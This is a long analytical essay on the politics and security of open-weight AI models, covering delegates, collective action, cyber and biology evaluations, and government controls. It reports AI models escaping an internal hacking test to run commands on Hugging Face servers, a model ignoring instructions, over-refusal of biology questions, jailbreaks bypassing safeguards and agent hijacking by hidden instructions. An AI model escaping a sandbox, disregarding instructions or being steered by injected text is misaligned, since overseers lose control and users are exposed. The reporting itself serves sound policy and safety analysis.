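Most people have no time to follow what their representatives do. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks AI could do it for them. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, from his newsletter Free Systems, he imagines everyone having an AI delegate that watches council and school board meetings, flags decisions that affect its owner, claims unpaid benefits, comments on proposed rules and suggests how to vote. An earlier study of American newspapers gives some reason for hope. It found that where coverage of politicians was better, voters knew more about them and the politicians worked harder.

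Hall sees a problem in who controls an AI that acts on a person's behalf. If someone asks an AI to file a complaint against the company that built it, the company may have trained it to hold back, or may alter it overnight. Owning the weights keeps any company or official from quietly changing the model, and makes it easier to detect whether it was trained to hold back. This seems to be the best political argument for running a model at home.

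A model run at home would share a rented model's other faults, and they might be worse because it is weaker. Hall's group found that agents doing repetitive, grinding work became more likely to voice Marxist grievances, which is a problem if an agent is supposed to stick to its owner's opinions. In another experiment, an AI gave much the same advice on shareholder votes as professional advisers, but small changes to a proposal's wording could reverse its advice. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website more easily than the newspapers. Hall expects researchers to fix such faults through low-stakes experiments. He consults for Meta and for the crypto business of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both signed the July letter.

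Better advice still works only where institutions have to respond to the people who use it. Taiwanese farmers in 1970 would have learned more about the Kuomintang from a good AI, but they could not have voted the party out. If everyone had an AI delegate, the delegates could also flood officials with comments and complaints, which might make each one easier to ignore.

### Getting millions of owners to act together

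Even well-informed owners may do nothing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when everyone benefits from a success whether or not they helped, each person would rather leave the work to others. If stopping a tyrant is worth $10,000 to each owner, and one more participant raises the chance of success by one in a million, then taking part is worth one cent to a purely selfish owner, who might lose a job or go to prison for it. People often act together anyway, out of anger, loyalty or a sense of duty, but they also hold back because they can't tell how many others will join.

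AI could do a good deal to reduce that uncertainty. An owner's agent could find others with the same grievance, negotiate a common demand and hold a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed, as crowdfunding sites do with money. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing tools for co-operation and bargaining. A model that runs at home is also more private than a hosted one. The Forethought researchers want developers to log and review how people use powerful AI, which would help catch plotters but would also help a hostile government find organisers. The tyrants Aristotle described banned clubs and sent out spies for the same purpose.

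Negotiating through agents is hard. When Hall asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they accomplished almost nothing. He thinks better design can solve this. Drago and Laine are more doubtful that better coordination will come in time, because they expect AI to replace workers before it transforms how people co-operate. It is also risky for everyone to use the same few models. A trick that fooled one owner's agent would probably fool many others, so an opponent might break up a movement with one well-written message.

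Owners who co-operate also need something to withhold, and copies of a model do not provide it. They could still withhold their money from an AI company, and a boycott is easier to keep up when they have their own copies to use instead. Against a government, they would have to rely on other leverage, such as votes, taxes and permission to build data centres. They could use AI to organise a tax strike, but it would have little force if AI companies paid most of the tax.

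### Why firms may centralise anyway

Wide ownership may also be hard to sustain economically. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge it needs is local and hard to write down. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this to companies. A café manager who knows the neighbourhood's tastes should own the ovens, since she will then put more effort into learning what sells. But AI can turn much of her knowledge into data that head office can copy, and it lets head office keep track of far more cafés.

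Their model makes the second effect precise. Suppose a company has *N* similar branches and head office can follow *K* of them. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination with other branches multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and *α* the proportion of that value, before the multiplication, that she could get working alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

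With ten branches and an *α* of 0.2, if head office can follow only two branches, coordination has to multiply the value of effort more than sixfold for the condition to hold. If AI lets head office follow all ten, a factor of 1.25 is enough. Central ownership can sometimes be better even when the condition fails, so the formula can understate the case for central ownership.

The history of retailing fits the prediction. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each one stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Cheap imports and other changes also favoured the chains. But personal computers became ordinary shop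 equipment over the same decades, so their spread, the precedent that encourages Barak, did not stop small owners from losing ground.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic concentration can affect politics, because bigger companies can lobby more effectively and those that control how people search for and summarise information can influence public debate. They also list forces that favour local control: people may want a human judge or therapist, laws can require one, and a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant one.

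In their model, AI can also help small owners. If head office's expertise becomes easy to copy, local ownership can become workable. A village pharmacist with an open-weight model could have much of what a chain's specialists know. But her AI would have sales data from only one shop, while the chain's would have data from thousands. Rules that made large companies share data, or let customers take their own data elsewhere, might help her more than a better model would.

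## Does wide ownership help attackers more than defenders?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can download them too. The developer can then no longer close a criminal's account, strengthen the safeguards when someone finds a way around them, or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards.

The harm from wide ownership depends on misuse uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone beyond the other tools available to them. Advice that anyone can find in a library provides no uplift. An open-weight model also provides little uplift to someone who could get the same help from a closed one, and criminals do use closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The company noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned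 the victims. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer could not have noticed the activity.

Defenders get the same model, so it also matters whether the technology helps attackers or defenders more once everyone has it. This offence-defence balance looks quite different in computer security than in biology.

### How far open models trail at hacking

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in July 2026 by comparing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

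AISI first tested the models on 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

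Real break-ins take many steps, so AISI also used simulated company networks. The one it describes in most detail has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

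AISI trusts the results from the 70 tasks more than those from the simulated networks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a network lacks hacking skill or just lost track of a long plan. The networks have no security staff or alarms, so a model that broke into one might still fail against a well-defended company. But AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

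AISI concludes that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. But the gap may not have narrowed. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months, for a newer model on different tests, falls inside both ranges.

AISI also found that a full attempt at the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek has since raised its own. Even at 4.6 times the old price, an attacker could try V4-Pro 15 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus. Many attackers don't need a particular victim and can tolerate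 frequent failure, so a cheap model that rarely succeeds may suit them better than an expensive one that usually does.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders can use the best closed models now, they have a few months to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities but without the safeguards. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

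### GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and was improved only through further training. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, says its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected and more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation, which means using a flaw in a system to attack it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had also let the model practise security tasks, so the improvement was not simply an accident.

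In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, but worse than both at turning flaws into working exploits. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were released.

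In April, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's 29 September report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues think this significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they add that defenders can use the model too.

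Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. By this measure, it took under five months for an open model to roughly match a closed one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its warnings also serve its own interests, but others have reached similar conclusions about the model's ability. The US government's CAISI had already judged it the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but failed the other ten.

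Irregular found that some of the model's skill came from memory. In tests where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, it had recalled the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, so these results overstate how well it would do on private software it has never seen. In other tests, it kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular told it not to. This also matters to defenders, because a company that lets such a model operate freely on its network relies on it to follow instructions.

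The open models of a month earlier were much weaker. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation, higher than GLM-5.2. The benchmark gives credit for each milestone toward a working exploit, and K3 never completed an exploit. The best closed models completed an average of 20 out of 41 exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### What people have done with open models

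A security consultant told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, before GLM-5.3 existed (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents, software that lets a model take actions, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack may not have involved an open-weight model, though, because open-source agents can also run on closed models.

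On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the worst predictions, because if the model had turned thousands of amateurs into capable hackers, a few careless ones would probably have been caught by then. But five or six weeks is a short time, since companies often discover a breach months after it happens. Investigators can rarely tell which model helped an attacker, and with an open-weight model, no developer has records they can check.

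There is one good documented example of open models helping defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, suffered a breach involving OpenAI's models. Guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help with the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The nonprofit SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI considered this a safety failure, but it made the model useful to Hugging Face because investigating a break-in involves many of the same questions as planning one.

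Baptista and Chen report a broader version of this argument from Z.ai, which argues that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't decide who gets them. Large companies can apply for access to restricted models such as Mythos, but a volunteer who maintains one widely used program may not know where to apply. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which would help the volunteer even if Z.ai had never published the weights.

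A defender who uses an AI agent gives attackers a new target, because attackers can try to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known attack of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. More determined testers hijacked it, and they needed fewer attempts than they did against closed American models.

### Why more investment can end up favouring defenders

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict, the increase often favours attackers at first and defenders later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Suppose two small armies face each other across a long border. If both double in size, the invader benefits more, because the defenders still can't guard every road and the invader has more troops to send down an unguarded one. Once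 the defenders have enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides no longer helps the invader.

Software can work in the same way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss, an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). As better AI raises *p* for both sides, this average rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls towards zero.

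The fall depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If they repair only a fraction *r* of them, the number becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the number never falls, however good the tools become. So access to AI helps them in the long run only if they can also fix most of what it finds.

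A head start helps defenders a great deal. Suppose software has 100 flaws and attackers can find half of them. If defenders have a better model that finds 90%, and they repair all they find, five usable flaws remain, instead of 25 if defenders also find only half. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, and it favours keeping the best models closed for a while. The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attackers know about. This is a good argument for open weights, but only for defenders who run the model and make the repairs before attackers run it.

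### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

The companies that signed July's open letter on open-weight models claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that the opposite seemed at least as likely and that testing should settle the question. The year's security record gives some support to both positions.

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders can repair only the flaws they know about. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, much the same share as before. Supporters of open models can fairly say that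 the many newly discovered flaws have not led to attacks on the same scale.

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, the number rose because there were many more flaws. Attackers exploited about 1,400 of this year's flaws, or 1.4%, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. So attackers seem to have kept pace with defenders. This year's figure counts only the attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers will go on exploiting some of this year's flaws for years on systems that nobody updates.

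Large companies can fix flaws very quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Other software has a long queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is about 4% fixed, far below the half that the simple model requires. The true figure is probably higher, because some reports were recent and some maintainers will have fixed flaws without anyone updating the list. But an open-source maintainer who gets fifty reports in a week has to check each one, write the fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. AI could do more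 of this work, so the queue may shrink.

The most serious test came in October, when security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK.

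So the defenders coped, even though GLM-5.3 had been freely available for weeks. But extraordinary publicity helped them. A flaw in an obscure program might expose thousands of small organisations that never hear about it.

Most of this evidence concerns AI in general rather than open weights. Researchers used closed models to find the PHP flaws and those on Anthropic's list. Their success shows that defenders benefit from strong AI, but it gives no reason to publish the weights. The letter's signatories have two better arguments for publishing, which are the Hugging Face case and the security team that can't legally or safely send its source code to another company. For software, access to open models probably does little net harm to organisations that install updates promptly, and could help them. It is likely to hurt those that can't update, such as hospitals with old equipment, because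 more attackers will be able to exploit flaws that the hospitals already know about.

### Crimes that need little skill

Some misuse needs far less capability than hacking. A person can use a small model on an ordinary home computer to write scam messages, harass somebody or make fake sexual images, including images of children. The models people already have are good enough for these crimes, so it doesn't matter that open models lag behind closed ones. For the same reason, a developer can't prevent these crimes by keeping its next model closed.

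The victims also can do little to protect themselves with a model of their own. A bank can use AI to spot suspicious payments, but no software protects a teenager whose classmates have shared a fake picture. Victims depend on the police, schools and the websites that spread the pictures. So open weights help the offenders more than the victims, though each offender can harm far fewer people than a pandemic would.

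### What trials have shown about biology

SaferAI also gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks useful for both medicine and making weapons. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the tasks. Tests like these measure a model's knowledge, but not how much it would help a novice do the laboratory work.

Researchers measure how much AI helps attackers by running controlled trials in which some people work with an AI model and others with only the internet. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Partly because of such results, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models.

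Laboratory work gave a much smaller effect. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group that had internet access but no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Their pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data fit anything from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

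The two results are compatible. Writing a plan uses knowledge that models have in abundance, but laboratory work also depends on manual skills that people mostly learn by practice, such as handling a sample without contaminating it. A beginner can fail at an early step, before reaching the part where the AI's knowledge would help.

Both trials used models from 2025. Open-weight models have since matched those models on most tests, so anyone can now get at least that much help without being monitored. It would take another trial to find out whether a model from late 2026 would help a beginner much more. The results are also weak evidence about people with laboratory training, who may gain more from a knowledgeable assistant because they can carry out its advice.

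### Expected deaths

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated the expected deaths from releasing open-weight models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use biological weapons. His estimate was about 100,000 deaths a year. This is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so it doesn't mean that 100,000 people would die in a typical year.

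Most of the total comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. He thought the release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. Worse pandemics or smaller attacks could also make up part of the difference.

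The estimate assumes that otherwise nobody would publish the weights of such capable models and developers would guard the closed ones well. If closed models were easy to misuse, open weights would add less risk. The estimate also assumes that society's defences against disease stay much as they are. Above all, it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to cause a pandemic, which nobody knows. Greenblatt worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do.

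In August 2025 he estimated far fewer expected deaths, about 2,000, from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. He thought there was only about a 25% chance that it had reached the dangerous level. Other developers had already published comparable models, so OpenAI's release added less danger than it otherwise would have. Other people doubted that the model was dangerous at all, because it got so many facts wrong.

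Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss-120b. He thought there was roughly a 30% chance that AI systems would eventually take control from people, and that open weights reduced this danger by letting outside researchers study the models. He thought this benefit probably outweighed the deaths, though he called them a large tax in blood for an uncertain gain. He would not campaign for such releases, and thought that people worried about an AI takeover should not campaign against them either. He expected open weights to do more harm than good once models could significantly speed up AI research, but was unsure whether people should campaign against releases even then. Critics pointed out that safety researchers had mostly worked with small open models and barely used the largest ones. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep much of the benefit. People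 who think an AI takeover is much less likely than 30% would also have less reason to accept the deaths.

### The record of bioterrorism

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander finds the history of bioterrorism somewhat reassuring. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one, and the list leaves out plotters who were caught before they released anything. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, don't spread from person to person. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. At that early stage, anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one, and governments would have time to react.

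Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It tried several times to kill people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody, and the cult turned to chemicals.

But a median of zero is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate. If terrorists caused a pandemic once every 300 years and each one killed 30 million people, the median annual death toll would be zero and the average would be 100,000. The record of failed attacks is too short for us to know whether such a disaster happens every 300 years or every 30,000, and almost all of the attackers had no help from AI.

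The most skilful attack on the list, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the army's biodefence laboratory. Few people with that training have wanted to kill strangers, but AI could give some of the same expertise to people who do. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that in 2025 it could not yet do this for beginners.

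Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking will alarm people first in any case. His reply is weaker for biology than for hacking. A government can prepare for a bigger anthrax attack after a small one, but if the first successful attack uses a contagious disease, the government will react only after the disease has begun to spread.

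### Why bodies are harder to protect than software

Amodei worries that a capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccines. It succeeded but was still slow compared with a software update. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December, after trials had shown that they worked. By the end of 2021, only about half of the world's people were fully vaccinated.

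AI could shorten some of this, especially the design, but design was already the quickest part. People still have to test a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and administer them, and some people will refuse. By contrast, Microsoft can send the same fix to every Windows computer in a day.

The pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe depends on there being a limited number of gaps that defenders can close. A software patch closes a gap for everyone who installs it, but a new vaccine may protect against only one virus and its close relatives, so an attacker can switch to another. Clean indoor air and good masks work against many diseases at once, and so do checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could refuse to supply dangerous sequences. If governments put enough of these defences in place, defence might eventually win in biology too. Greenblatt thinks much better technology of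 this kind would remove the danger entirely, but it doesn't exist yet.

A household's copy of a model would contribute almost nothing to such defences. It might give its owner sensible medical advice, but the owner couldn't test or manufacture a vaccine. The people who can are in drug companies, universities and health agencies, and developers could identify them and give them access to closed models. Attackers are anonymous, so they gain more than defenders do from a model that anyone can download. In biology, then, wide ownership looks worse than restricted access once a model can really help a beginner produce a contagious disease.

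Restricting access also harms legitimate users. Alexander complains that Claude Fable refused to answer a biology question, and such refusals can stop a student or a scientist in a small laboratory from doing their work. An open model would serve them better, unless developers found a reliable way to check who they were.

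## Can spreading AI widely end up concentrating power?

Releasing AI models widely could help a few people rule everyone else, although people who defend open-weight models on political grounds expect it to prevent this. If someone used an open-weight model in a serious attack, a government might respond by taking powers that it never gives back. People plotting to seize power can download the same models as everyone else, and dictators and large companies can run them on far more machines. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that free models could drive private investors out of AI and leave the state to supply it.

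### A reason to watch everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a widely available technology could push a free society towards total surveillance. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. In any large population a few people want to kill as many people as they can, so cities would have survived only if the police could stop nearly all of them before they acted.

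The more people who have a dangerous ability, the more people the police must watch. Suppose one person in ten million would start a pandemic if they could. If only 1,000 laboratory workers know how, there is about a one in 10,000 chance that any of them would. If a billion people know how, about 100 of them would try, and nobody could identify them in advance.

Bostrom describes an extreme solution in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a constant feed to AI systems, which alert officers to anything suspicious. He admits that a tyrant could use the same system, and suggests that several independent parties should have to agree before anyone sees the recordings.

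Bostrom's argument applies only to technology that would let beginners cause a catastrophe. AI did not give beginners that ability in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and people can repair most of the damage that hackers do. If a model did give them that ability, keeping it on a few companies' servers would take far less surveillance than giving everyone a copy and watching them all. So his argument is a good reason to hold back that ability, but not to hold back models that lack it.

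### After the first serious attack

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander expects governments to react more crudely. He thinks the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but loves reacting after a disaster, as it did after the September 11 attacks and COVID. He predicts that criminals will use an open model to do billions of dollars of damage, and that everyone will then panic and ban open weights. He would rather wait for this than campaign for a ban now, because he thinks campaigners would use up their influence and still lose.

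Two scares in 2026 did not lead to a ban. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and run commands on Hugging Face's servers (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). The PHP flaws followed in October. But the models that got into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and nobody traced mass attacks on PHP to an open model, so neither was the kind of attack Alexander has in mind.

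A ban on open models would stop new releases more easily than it would remove existing copies. In *Kimi K3*, from his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can effectively ban digital products, especially from bad actors. Officials could order hosting companies to drop open models, but that would take the large ones away from ordinary customers without affecting criminals who have their own machines. To remove every copy, officials would have to search private computers.

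Governments have rarely given up powers they took after terrorist attacks. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001. Barack Obama renewed it in both his terms and Donald Trump did not end it, according to ERC Securing Europe, a history project at Utrecht University. *Anti-Terrorism Laws and Powers* (Braml, 2021) lists the main measures that the G20 countries passed after 2001 and marks only one as dropped, India's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2002. France lifted its state of emergency in 2017 after two years but wrote some of its provisions into permanent law. In 2020 Germany removed the time limit from security laws that parliament had passed as temporary.

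Braml's list slightly overstates how much survived. It includes Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2005 as still in force, but parliament repealed that act in 2011 and replaced its control orders with milder restrictions. Germany's constitutional court also struck down several measures, including permission to shoot down hijacked airliners. But India's repeal of its 2002 act changed less than it appears to, because the same government moved several of the act's provisions into another law.

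Researchers disagree about how much harm counterterrorism laws do. Bolleyer (2019), in *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?*, found that legal limits on liberty had generally grown in five Western countries, though by very different amounts. Shor, Baccini and colleagues (2017), in *Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties*, compared what governments did between 1976 and 2009 and found that new laws led to more repression in countries that were already moderately repressive, but that the effect faded in countries with little repression. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that a state of emergency generally brought substantially more repression. In *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), they concluded that counterterrorist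 laws as such have few effects, and that governments respond to the attacks themselves.

These results are reassuring about established democracies, but Shor and colleagues measured freedom of speech, religion, assembly and movement, not privacy. This is a large gap because much of what democracies kept after 2001 was surveillance, such as stored phone records and fingerprints, and a government worried about AI misuse would want more of it. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy most by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics. A security apparatus that grows during an emergency could remain after the emergency ends.

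Although citizens lost some freedom, they kept the power to remove their rulers. Voters in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia later replaced the governments that passed these laws. But agencies at that time collected far more data than their staff could read, and AI can now read it for them.

Boaz Barak warns that Americans gave up too much freedom to fight real spies and terrorists. On Windows on Theory, he asks people to test how serious AI's risks are and how well the safeguards work. This is good advice, but Alexander is predicting what governments will do, and a history of overreaction makes his prediction more likely to come true. Someone who accepts Barak's history could therefore oppose restrictions on principle, or support delaying a dangerous model to avoid setting off a panic.

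### The order that switched off Fable

On 12 June 2026, without waiting for an attack, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company gives its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

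David Sacks, defending the government, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

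Others also doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, but the order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that a customer who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code. Calling the answer an export of the model is therefore a considerable stretch.

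The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its future models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The two sides settled the matter in private letters. The Center for Data Innovation complains in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that they published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

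Earlier in the year, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Outsiders could not check whether officials wanted to punish the company in June, because the officials had presented their evidence verbally.

The order supports Alexander's forecast, since officials acted within days over a disputed weakness. But it is poor evidence that open weights cause such seizures of control. The government could switch Fable off because one company held every copy. If Anthropic had published the weights, officials would have needed much more intrusive powers to do the same.

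### The ban on Chinese models that never came

US officials had tried for a year to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against them, and the National Security Agency considered a public warning. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked both efforts, Axios reported. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

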